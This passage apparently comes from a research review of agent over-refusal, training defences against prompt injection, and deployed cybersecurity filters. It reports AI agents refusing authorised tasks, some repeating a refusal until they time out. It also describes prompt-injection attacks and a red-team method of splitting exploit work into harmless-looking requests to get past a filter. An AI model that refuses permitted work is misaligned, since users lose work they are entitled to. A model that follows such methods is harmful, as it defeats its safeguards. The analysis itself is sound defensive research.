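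Explaining a request's purpose to a subagent may not help, because the students' explanations may have made the models more likely to refuse. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. But students may have mentioned authorisation more often when asking for something sensitive, which could also explain the difference. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claims of authorisation, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is only weak evidence that the claims caused refusals, because rerunning prompts that a model has just refused can lower the rate by chance.

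Developers have good reason not to make models automatically trust claims of authorisation, since attackers also make such claims. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, which Anthropic lists as a weakness.

### Refusal rates in agents

Agents rarely refuse routine work. Sun and colleagues studied how agents behave at different points in a session by giving seven open-weight models ordinary tool tasks, such as reading emails and checking account balances. At the start of a session, six of the models refused fewer than 1% of these tasks, while the seventh, a small Gemma 4 model, refused 15.7%.

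Results change when harmless work looks risky. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 families of tasks with four versions each. One version is plainly harmless. Another requires the same safe sequence of actions but is worded alarmingly, while making clear that the user has permission. The other two are harmful, one openly and one disguised as routine work. A language model simulated the tools, and judge models scored the full trajectories and the final state of the environment.

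| Model or scaffold | Alarming but authorised tasks completed | Disguised harmful tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw scaffold | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Grok-4.5 | 52.0% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

These are completion rates, so some failures could reflect a lack of skill. However, the standard Qwen model completed only 41% as many of the authorised tasks as the uncensored version, which suggests that skill wasn't the main problem, although the two versions may differ in more than their refusals. The uncensored version also acted unsafely on about a third of the disguised harmful tasks.

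Claude Opus 4.8 handled 80.3% of tasks correctly across all four versions. Assuming roughly equal numbers of each version, it must have completed at least about 81% of the plainly harmless tasks to reach that average, even if it made no mistakes on the harmful ones. Its completion rate therefore fell by at least half when the wording became alarming, although the safe sequence of actions stayed the same.

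Kimi K3 completed twice as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 and had the same safety score on the disguised ones, so blocking harm doesn't require this much over-refusal. The OpenClaw scaffold, which encourages a model to keep using its tools until the task is done, helped GPT-5.5 complete more authorised tasks without reducing that safety score.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because the study deliberately used difficult cases, and 507 of its 1,000 families concern cybercrime. The scoring is also somewhat loose. Human and automatic helpfulness scores were within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons, but on a scale of 0 to 3, one point can separate a pass from a fail. The study doesn't break its results down by number of steps, so it doesn't measure how failures compound.

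Counting refusals directly is also difficult, because a model may decline a step when it lacks the necessary tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals by the reason the model gives. On harmful AgentHarm requests, Qwen3-8B cited only harm in 84% of cases and both harm and missing tools in another 12%. If an agent declines harmless work because a tool is missing, developers should fix the scaffold rather than the safety training.

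Giving a model tools can also make it less cautious. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text, with and without tools. The models failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often, on average, when they had tools. An agent can therefore be too cautious about authorised work and still fail to refuse harmful requests more often than a chatbot does.

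### Refusals that lead to more refusals

Earlier mistakes in a model's input can make later mistakes more likely, and an experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that earlier refusals can also make later refusals more likely. They filled the start of a session with harmful requests and short refusals, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent refused those tasks.

| Model | No earlier refusals | After 5 refusals | After 20 refusals |
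|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Task performance also fell. With twenty earlier refusals in its history, Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped by about 20 points on API-Bank and 8 points on the multi-turn BFCL tasks. On average, the seven models' scores on both benchmarks barely changed when the history contained ordinary completed tasks instead, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the drop.

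This is direct evidence of one way over-refusal could compound, but it doesn't show that this happens in real workflows. The planted refusals were correct answers to harmful requests, and a needless refusal of one step in a harmless task might have a different effect. Twenty refusals is also a lot for one session, unless a scaffold keeps retrying a step that the model refuses. Because the models differed so much, a developer would have to test the particular model in use.

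### Remedies and their cost in safety

Xue and colleagues paired 248 of their harmless rewritten requests with helpful answers and used these in place of the 22,000 ordinary examples in the training data. The Llama 3 model then refused 1% of the mathematics problems instead of 96%. It refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts instead of nearly all of them, but this was still more than the 17% it had refused before any safety training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the share that got past the model's refusals rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, that share rose from 8% to 25%.

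Contrastive training works on the model's internal representations. It pulls examples of the same kind closer together and pushes harmful requests away from harmless ones that resemble them. Chen and colleagues combined this with a correction to the gradients. When the model trains on an alarming but harmless example, their method, GOAL, removes the part of the update that lies in the directions associated with refusing. They compared it with DCR, which adds a contrastive stage before safety training, and with a method that removes a direction linked to false refusals without further training. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

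| Method | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered | Safety score on harmful prompts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 99.8% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 97.9% | 47.0% |
| False-refusal direction removed | 67.9% | 97.7% | 46.5% |
| DCR | 73.0% | 96.5% | 44.1% |
| GOAL | 77.0% | 98.6% | 46.8% |

Removing the direction lowered safety by about two percentage points on this model. On Gemma-7B, it lowered safety by three and a half points for a much smaller gain, with the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered rising from 62% to 67%. DCR also lowered Llama's general-knowledge score. GOAL had the best balance, but all these tests use single prompts, so they don't show that an agent would finish more work.

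Removing the wrong direction can do much more damage. Maskey and colleagues removed the general direction for refusing harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B. Needless refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals also fell, from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted the activations separately for each task eliminated needless refusals, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. An agent using this method would also have to identify its current task reliably, and might become easier to misuse whenever it identified the task correctly.

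Yang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a separate model with 14 billion parameters reads the agent's reasoning before each action and rewrites it if the agent is about to refuse authorised work or do something forbidden. The agent then chooses its action again. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold, this raised completion of tasks that looked alarming but were authorised by an average of 18.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled from 28.7% to 57.8%, and it still handled 99.5% of the disguised harmful tasks safely.

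That result required training the rewriting model. With an untrained version, GPT-5.5 completed 46.7% of the authorised tasks, but its safety score on the disguised harmful tasks fell to 87.6%. GuardAgent, which writes a program to check tool calls, lowered completion to 18.2%. Even with the trained version, GPT-5.5's safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Its score on the disguised harmful tasks hadn't changed, so the extra unsafe behaviour must have come from the openly harmful tasks or the harmless ones.

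## Training agents to resist prompt injection

Unlike the harmful user requests that refusal training addresses, prompt injections come from the material an agent reads. In the date-function bug fix, an attacker could leave a comment under the bug report telling the agent to upload the project's passwords first. Several groups have run the same multi-step tasks on models with and without training against such attacks. These comparisons are the most direct test so far of whether a safety intervention breaks workflows.

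### StruQ and SecAlign

Three related defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, divide the model's input into a trusted part, whose instructions the model should follow, and an untrusted part, which it should treat only as data. Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of the papers on all three.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) put a small program in front of the model. The program marks the start of each part of the prompt with reserved tokens and deletes those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged and added a second instruction to any data in the rest. The target answer always responded only to the real instruction.

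The defense barely reduced the quality of single answers. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older model, the defended Llama-7B won as often as the undefended one, and Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7% with the defense. Training Llama to reject inputs with fake markers also made it reject some clean inputs, and its win rate fell from 67.2% to 60.3%. The final defense leaves out this training.

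StruQ trains on right answers only. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added wrong ones. In one of their examples, the instruction is to write a Python function, the data describes a test for prime numbers, and the planted instruction asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the function. The answer to avoid, $y_l$, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training minimises

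$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta (d_w - d_l)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1. To get $d_w$, divide the probability that the model in training gives to $y_w$ by the probability that the original model gives to it, and take the natural logarithm. The same calculation for $y_l$ gives $d_l$. At the start the two models agree, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the function and halves that of the dinosaur answer, the loss falls to 0.63.

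Chen and colleagues never used a refusal as the preferred answer in training because they wanted the model to finish the real task even under attack. Their defended version of Llama-3-8B did as well as the original on single answers.

### Agents that ignored the user

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B and found that it severely impaired the model's performance as an agent. They ran AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, such as managing files and making payments, and checked whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The table compares versions of the training that differ in where the planted instruction appears and who wrote the example answers.

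| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| SecAlign | 85.8% | 65.4% | 6.2% |
| Instruction always last, model's own answers | 82.1% | 59.9% | 15.5% |
| Position varied, an older model's answers | 85.9% | 68.1% | 15.5% |
| Meta SecAlign (position varied, own answers) | 85.9% | 67.6% | 84.5% |

SecAlign lowered the model's MMLU score by half a point, but the agent succeeded on nine-tenths fewer tasks. Chance can't explain this, even with only 97 tasks, because the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 2% to 13% with SecAlign and 49% to 70% without it. The model in the fourth row matched the original on both knowledge tests but succeeded on three-quarters fewer tasks. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by 4 and 7 points, but those drops didn't suggest such a large loss.

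The researchers traced much of the trouble to a shortcut. SecAlign always puts the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is the user's request, which follows a system message full of general instructions. When asked to read a file of landlord notices and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty message.

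Meta SecAlign places about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also uses the original model's own answers as training examples, much as Xie and colleagues did for refusals. Untrusted material gets its own message type, "input". The defended model then called the file-reading tool as it should.

Meta SecAlign scored 84.5%, well above the undefended Llama's 59.8%. The undefended model often failed to produce a tool call that the software could run, or kept restarting the same calls. The training removed both problems, for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not establish. The gain did not extend to three other models, which completed one or two fewer tasks out of 97 with the defence.

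An average over many tests can hide a collapse like SecAlign's. Chen and colleagues also found that average usefulness barely changed as a developer strengthened or weakened Meta SecAlign after training. But they weighted each test by its number of questions, and AgentDojo contributes only 97 of about 43,000. A drop from 59.8% to 6.2% on AgentDojo would therefore lower the average by about a tenth of a percentage point.

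### Refusals and retries over ten steps

Li and Zhao ran the same 97 tasks on smaller models with a ten-step limit. To test whether the defences overreact to suspicious wording, they added an attack-like phrase to each tool result with 30% probability. They also recorded what each model did on its first step, before it received any tool results.

| Model | Valid first action | Refused | Malformed | Completed | Timed out |
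|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| with StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| with SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

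The paper illustrates the failures with a request to find the quarterly report in the documents folder. The undefended Llama finishes in two steps by listing the files in the folder and naming Q1_2024_report.pdf. The SecAlign version has the same tools but replies that it cannot access files or directories. The scaffold prompts it again with a message such as "Previous attempt failed. Try alternative approach", and the model keeps refusing until the run times out at step 10.

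In another example, the user wants to move $500 into savings if the bank balance is above $1,000. Mistral-7B with SecAlign checks the balance correctly and finds $1,247.50. It then states that it cannot proceed with financial transactions, and repeats this nine times.

Meta SecAlign completed only one task fewer than the undefended Llama. The comparison is inexact because Meta SecAlign was built on Llama-3.1-8B, while the undefended model was Llama-3-8B. In a separate run, Li and Zhao labeled tool results with the "input" message type that Meta SecAlign expects, and its completion rate rose to 89.7%, slightly above the undefended model's.

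Developers can use this message type for tool results without knowing which content is malicious. The label records where the text came from, which the scaffold already has on record, so a harmless web page gets the same label as a malicious one. The objection that the message type is impractical because developers would have to identify malicious content has more force when a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, since the trusted and untrusted text then arrive in one message.

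### What "completed" means

The completed and timed-out runs add up to 100% in every row of the table, so there is no separate category for runs that finish with a wrong answer. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether these runs count as completed. Its list of metrics defines a task as complete when the agent finishes with the correct result, but according to its account of retries, the software treats a wrong answer as completion and ends the run.

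Later results suggest that Li and Zhao's figures count every task the agent finished, whether or not the answer was right. They report that Meta SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter version completed 85.6% of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 23.7% by the benchmark's own checks. The two groups used different set-ups, but if both figures measured correct answers, that difference would have to explain a gap of about 62 percentage points.

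The run lengths support the same conclusion. With StruQ, 40 of the Llama runs ended by step 2, but only 22 runs began with a valid action. In at least 18 runs, then, the agent must have failed its first step and immediately given a final answer. AgentDojo tasks require tool calls, so the agent almost certainly ended those runs without doing the work.

Six of the seven average run lengths that Li and Zhao report are inconsistent with their counts of how many runs ended after 1–2, 3–5, 6–9 and 10 steps. For the undefended Llama, those counts allow an average of at most 4.8 steps, but the paper gives 5.32.

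The agent often recovered from a failed first step, at least enough to finish the run. StruQ's version of Llama failed on the first step in 75 runs, but only 19 runs timed out, so at least 56 runs began with a refusal or a malformed command and still finished. We don't know how many of those runs produced the right result. If many didn't, StruQ did much more damage than the six-point drop in completion suggests.

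### Whether the models matched the published defences

Li and Zhao's description of SecAlign differs from the published method. They say it was trained on 30,000 agent tasks, where the preferred response to a planted instruction is a refusal such as "I cannot execute instructions from file contents". In the published method, the preferred response carries out the user's real task. A model trained to answer suspicious inputs with "I cannot" would probably refuse too often. The table is consistent with this, since every failed first step with SecAlign was a refusal. The shortcut that Chen and colleagues found in the larger Llama produced empty messages instead.

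Li and Zhao may also have formatted the input incorrectly. Their template puts the user's task in the user message, but the published version of SecAlign for Llama-3-8B takes the trusted instruction from the system message and treats the user message as untrusted data. If they used that version, they put the task where the model had been trained to ignore instructions. Chen and colleagues warn that performance may drop unpredictably when the format differs from the one used in training.

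Similar doubts apply to StruQ. The published version uses reserved tokens and a filter, while Li and Zhao describe XML tags and extra weight on the instruction during training. They considered whether the malformed commands came from a mismatch with their software. Their scaffold removes the XML tags before it reads a command, and when they inspected the invalid outputs by hand, most contained refusals, broken structure or incorrect commands. This is a reasonable check on the outputs, although the paper gives no counts. It doesn't test whether the input matched the inputs used in training, and it doesn't cover SecAlign.

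The experiment is still useful despite these doubts, because developers do retrain defences and put them into scaffolds that their inventors never tried, and the results show how badly that can go. Chen and colleagues' own finding also confirms that SecAlign can severely impair an agent. But the experiment doesn't support the broader claim in the title of Li and Zhao's paper, that defence training breaks agents, because Meta SecAlign is also a trained defence and hardly changed the completion rate.

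### One fault repeated at every retry

Li and Zhao describe the timeouts as a cascade in which early failures compound. Their figures show that the retries weren't independent. With SecAlign, Llama refused on the first step in 47.4% of runs. If every retry had been independent and had the same chance of refusal, ten refusals in a row would have occurred in about 0.06% of runs, but 36.1% timed out.

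This is probably because the same fault returned each time. The researchers had the model choose its most probable word at every step, which removed the random variation that might have produced a different reply. Each retry also added another refusal to the history, and Sun and colleagues' experiment with planted refusals suggests this can make further refusals more likely.

A fault like this turns one bad step into a failed task, but the loss need not grow with the length of the task. A model that refuses to open any folder fails both a two-step search and a forty-step bug fix. The ratio $R(n)$, the share of successes that survives the intervention, could therefore be very low yet stay constant as $n$ rises.

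The paper presents the distribution of run lengths as evidence of a cascade, because runs either finish within nine steps or time out at ten. But any agent would show this pattern, even one with no defence, because a run can end before the limit only if the agent finishes. To detect compounding, the researchers would have had to group tasks by the number of steps they require.

One result suggests that longer runs may carry more risk. Mistral-7B with SecAlign began with a valid action in 52 of its 97 runs, but 96 of the 97 timed out, so at least 51 runs started well and failed later, as in the bank transfer. If certain words in tool results trigger refusals, an agent that reads more results will encounter more of those words. For example, if 30% of results contained a suspicious phrase, an agent would have a 30% chance of seeing one in its first result and a 96% chance of seeing at least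 one in nine results.

Li and Zhao found some evidence that ordinary technical writing can have this effect. They tested the models on 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". One explained how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. Llama with StruQ refused 43 of the texts. Llama with SecAlign refused 15, 14 of which concerned security. But Li and Zhao chose texts that undefended models handled and defended ones tended not to, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would refuse in normal use.

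Meta SecAlign may even help a model handle text that looks like instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite sentences, such as commands, without carrying them out, it succeeded 19.8% of the time before the training and 78.9% afterwards. A coding agent has to do something similar when it edits a README file full of installation commands.

Repeated faults and compounding errors need different remedies. If small, unrelated errors accumulate, a developer can add tests that catch them, save checkpoints or divide the work into shorter tasks. These measures don't help if a model refuses to open files. More retries only use up the budget, so the scaffold should stop after a second identical refusal and alert someone. The lasting fix is to change the training or the input format. Chen and colleagues raised AgentDojo success from 15.5% to 84.5% by moving the planted instructions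 in the training data, without changing the agent's loop.

### Comparisons on the same base model

Wang and colleagues compared Meta SecAlign with the undefended model, both built on Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and Zhao had not done. They also tested their own defence, self-reflection fine-tuning, which uses whole agent runs instead of single questions.

They started from an expert's successful runs and inserted a planted instruction into about 38% of the tool results, at random positions. At each step the model in training proposed three possible actions, some of which followed the planted instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared these with the expert's action and wrote a short reflection. It restated the user's goal, pointed out any planted instruction, and explained why the expert's action was better. The model learned to write the reflection $r$ and then take the expert's action $a$, given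 the history $h$ of the run so far:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[\,p(r \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, r)\,\big]$$

The expert's action always continues the user's task, so the model trains on thousands of examples in which an agent keeps working despite an attack. The training set had 22,339 steps, built from 402 user tasks.

The table gives the number of harmless tasks that each model solved. AgentDyn's tasks take 7.1 steps on average.

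| Base model and tasks | No defence | Meta SecAlign | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AgentDojo (97 tasks) | 27 | 23 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AgentDyn (60 tasks) | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo (97 tasks) | 59 | not tested | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo (97 tasks) | 56 | not tested | 49 |

Meta SecAlign kept 85% of Llama's successes on AgentDojo and 43% on AgentDyn. This is consistent with a compounding loss, but the evidence is weak. On AgentDyn, Meta SecAlign had three successes to Llama's seven, a difference that could easily be chance, and Wang and colleagues took Meta SecAlign's results from runs that the benchmark's creators had released.

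AgentDyn also differs in that its tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a request to enter a one-time password or confirm a purchase. A model that has learned to ignore every instruction in a tool result will fail even short tasks of this kind. In the bug fix, it might ignore a repository note telling contributors how to run the tests.

Self-reflection training helped the weak Llama model on AgentDojo but reduced the number of successes for each of the stronger Qwen models by about an eighth to a sixth. Refusal training likewise helped weak tool users, which gained from the worked examples, and hurt a capable one. Llama may have improved simply because imitating an expert taught it to use tools better. Testing this would require a model trained on the same runs without the attacks. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with some or all of the reflections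 removed, but compared them only on resistance to attack.

On AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 516 tokens before the training and 443 after it, so the extra reasoning didn't make the agent slower, and longer reflections can't explain its losses.

Meta SecAlign seems to reduce a stronger model's task success only slightly. Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind the coding agent that averaged 61 steps on SWE-bench, solved 87 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks without the defence and 85 with it, with reasoning turned off in both cases. A benchmark of 97 short tasks is too small to show whether that difference is chance or a real loss of about 2%. If a long coding task were equivalent to ten AgentDojo tasks in a row, a 2% loss on each would remove about a fifth of the agent's successes.

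### Training on the whole run

Other defences from 2026 also train on complete runs and are designed to address the faults described above. *RAISED* (2026) identifies two ways training can interfere with harmless work. An agent may leave a task unfinished because it ignores necessary guidance in a tool result, as in AgentDyn. Training may also change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to attacks.

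To measure that shift, the researchers fed the original Gemma-4-12B model's answers to 500 ordinary questions into the trained versions, one token at a time, and compared each version's next-token probabilities with the original's. The longer supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization continued, the further the model moved from the original. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs, kept it close. The paper doesn't claim that this drift causes failed tasks, but the result is consistent with the advantage Meta SecAlign gets from using a model's own answers.

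*CoDeL* (2026) trains on runs with no attack, runs in which the agent resisted an attack, and corrected versions of runs in which the attack succeeded. To correct a run, it finds the point where the attacked run departs from a clean run of the same task and replaces the bad step with the clean run's next tool call. If the clean run has no next call, the model learns to give a short final answer, so that it doesn't end on an empty response as the SecAlign agents did.

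*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning and scores each run as a whole. The agent is rewarded for blocking a planted instruction only if it also completes the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to open the file that contains the instruction.

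## Safety filters and model fallback in deployed agents

Unlike training against prompt injection, a safety filter does not harm a workflow until it triggers. The damage depends on how often it triggers on harmless work and what happens to the unfinished task. The most useful evidence on both comes from Anthropic's figures for its Fable and Mythos models.

### Two stages of screening

Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, has a two-stage cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's system card, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic, and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The second stage is a separate language model trained to classify the escalated traffic. The outputs of both stages together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. When it does, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over on most interfaces.

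Two stages keep false alarms down because a harmless exchange has to set off both. Suppose the probe escalates 2% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 2.5% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is then

$$0.02 \times 0.025 = 0.0005$$

or 0.05%. These rates are invented for illustration. The same multiplication weakens the filter against harmful exchanges: if each stage catches 99% of those that reach it, the two together catch about 98%. A developer therefore has reason to let the probe escalate far too much and leave the second stage to clear the harmless traffic.

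To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cybersecurity exchanges and added variants that imitate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), then attacks generated by automated attackers. It weighted the data toward long agent runs because those make widespread abuse possible. This weighting should help the filter recognise harmful workflows, but the card gives no false-alarm rate for long harmless ones.

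*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a further check that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, and its answer includes a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, this check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

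That rate is tolerable when a flag only adds a conversation to a review queue, but a filter that blocked 1% of harmless exchanges at random would interrupt 87% of runs with 200 exchanges.

### Blocking harmless work on purpose

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work on Fable 5 into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the skill in question.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
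|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow, with some false alarms |

The blocks in the last two rows come largely from a deliberate choice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

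Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a safety filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million exchanges, it blocks 99 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. If a wider margin raised the catch rate to 99.5% and doubled the false alarms, the filter would stop one more harmful exchange for every thousand extra harmless ones it blocked. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how much harm a single missed exchange could do.

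Anthropic defends the margin by arguing that most jailbreaks are narrow, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filter gets material from the margin rather than a working attack. Tests on Fable 5.1 give this some support. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

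The testers got useful pieces from the model by splitting a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, without showing it the target or the goal. They did this in ten sessions, four of which ended in an exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. The filter blocked requests that stated the goal. If a developer responded by blocking more harmless-looking requests, the filter would also block requests that ordinary coding agents routinely make.

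### From one exchange to a whole run

The chance of a flag grows over a run, as the chance of a refusal does. If each harmless exchange independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a run of 200 exchanges has a $1 - 0.9995^{200}$, or 9.5%, chance of being interrupted. A developer who saw only the per-exchange rate would expect the filter to have little effect.

In practice, flags are unlikely to be independent of each other, because the filter responds to topics and most tasks stay on one topic. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all the cybersecurity capability tests Anthropic ran. The flagged text also stays in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that the original request may trigger the filter again if a user switches back to Fable after a fallback.

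The next table compares two invented workloads, each with an average flag rate of 0.05% per exchange. In the first, every exchange has the same chance of being flagged. In the second, 2% of tasks touch a sensitive topic and have a 2.5% chance of being flagged at each exchange, while the rest are never flagged.

| Exchanges per run | Interrupted runs, risk spread evenly | Interrupted runs, risk confined to 2% of tasks |
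|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 39.3% | 2.0% |

When flags cluster in the 2% of tasks that are sensitive, the share of all tasks interrupted levels off near 2%, however long the tasks run. But a security team whose tasks are all sensitive would have a 64% chance of an interruption in 40 exchanges and a 99% chance in 200. A filter that has little effect on average can therefore make long runs nearly impossible for some customers.

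Rates per session are hard to interpret too. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Heloir Yan objects in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session is not a request. A two-line chat and an overnight coding run each count as one session. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean a 40% chance of an interruption in a 200-exchange run. If flags were clustered, the chance could be far lower for most users.

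### The record from June to September 2026

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, with code demonstrating an exploit in one case. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on the model three days after it became available. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

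Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. The direct security benefit is doubtful, because in Anthropic's own tests several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company described the blocked behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. The change helped get Fable 5 back into use, but coding customers were interrupted more often, and the classifier blocked work they could do with other models.

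A short news summary, AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, mentions a drop of about 10 points on a coding benchmark compared with June. The drop was largest on observability tasks, which involve diagnosing faults from logs and monitoring data. A filter that reacted to debugging could produce this pattern, but the figure's origin is unclear, so it deserves little weight.

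Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that a narrower filter would delay the release by weeks or months. For an August update, it rewrote the rules that define harmless and dangerous content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so an agent doing professional drug research gains little from the update.

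With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. In a statement quoted by Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, Anthropic told users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The system card compares how often models blocked real coding sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

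These are all the provider's own figures, and they can't be combined into one current rate. The launch figure covers sessions of every kind, the August figure covers only biology fallbacks, and the September figure covers cybersecurity interventions in one product. The July increase has no figure.

A 60% drop in interventions may also produce a smaller drop in interrupted runs. In the even workload above, cutting the risk per exchange by 60% would lower the share of interrupted 200-exchange runs from 9.5% to 3.9%. On the sensitive tasks, it would lower the share only from 99% to 87%, because long runs on sensitive topics have so many chances to trigger the filter that at least one intervention remains likely.

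### The same weights with and without filters

Comparing Fable with Mythos is close to a controlled experiment because the two models share weights. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores on some benchmarks to the production safeguards, including fallback. The table combines results from both system cards and adds the share of Mythos's successes that Fable kept.

| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Share kept |
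|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer), version 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified, version 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 96% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5 | 45% | 42% | 93% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 92% |

On repairs to ordinary repositories, like the date-function bug fix, the filters lowered scores by half a point or less. Such a small drop doesn't prove that the filters rarely triggered, because Opus 4.8 can finish many of the same repairs. It scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro. If it did equally well on the tasks where the filters triggered, the gaps would imply fallbacks in about 7% of Verified runs and 3% of Pro runs. Both gaps are small enough to be noise.

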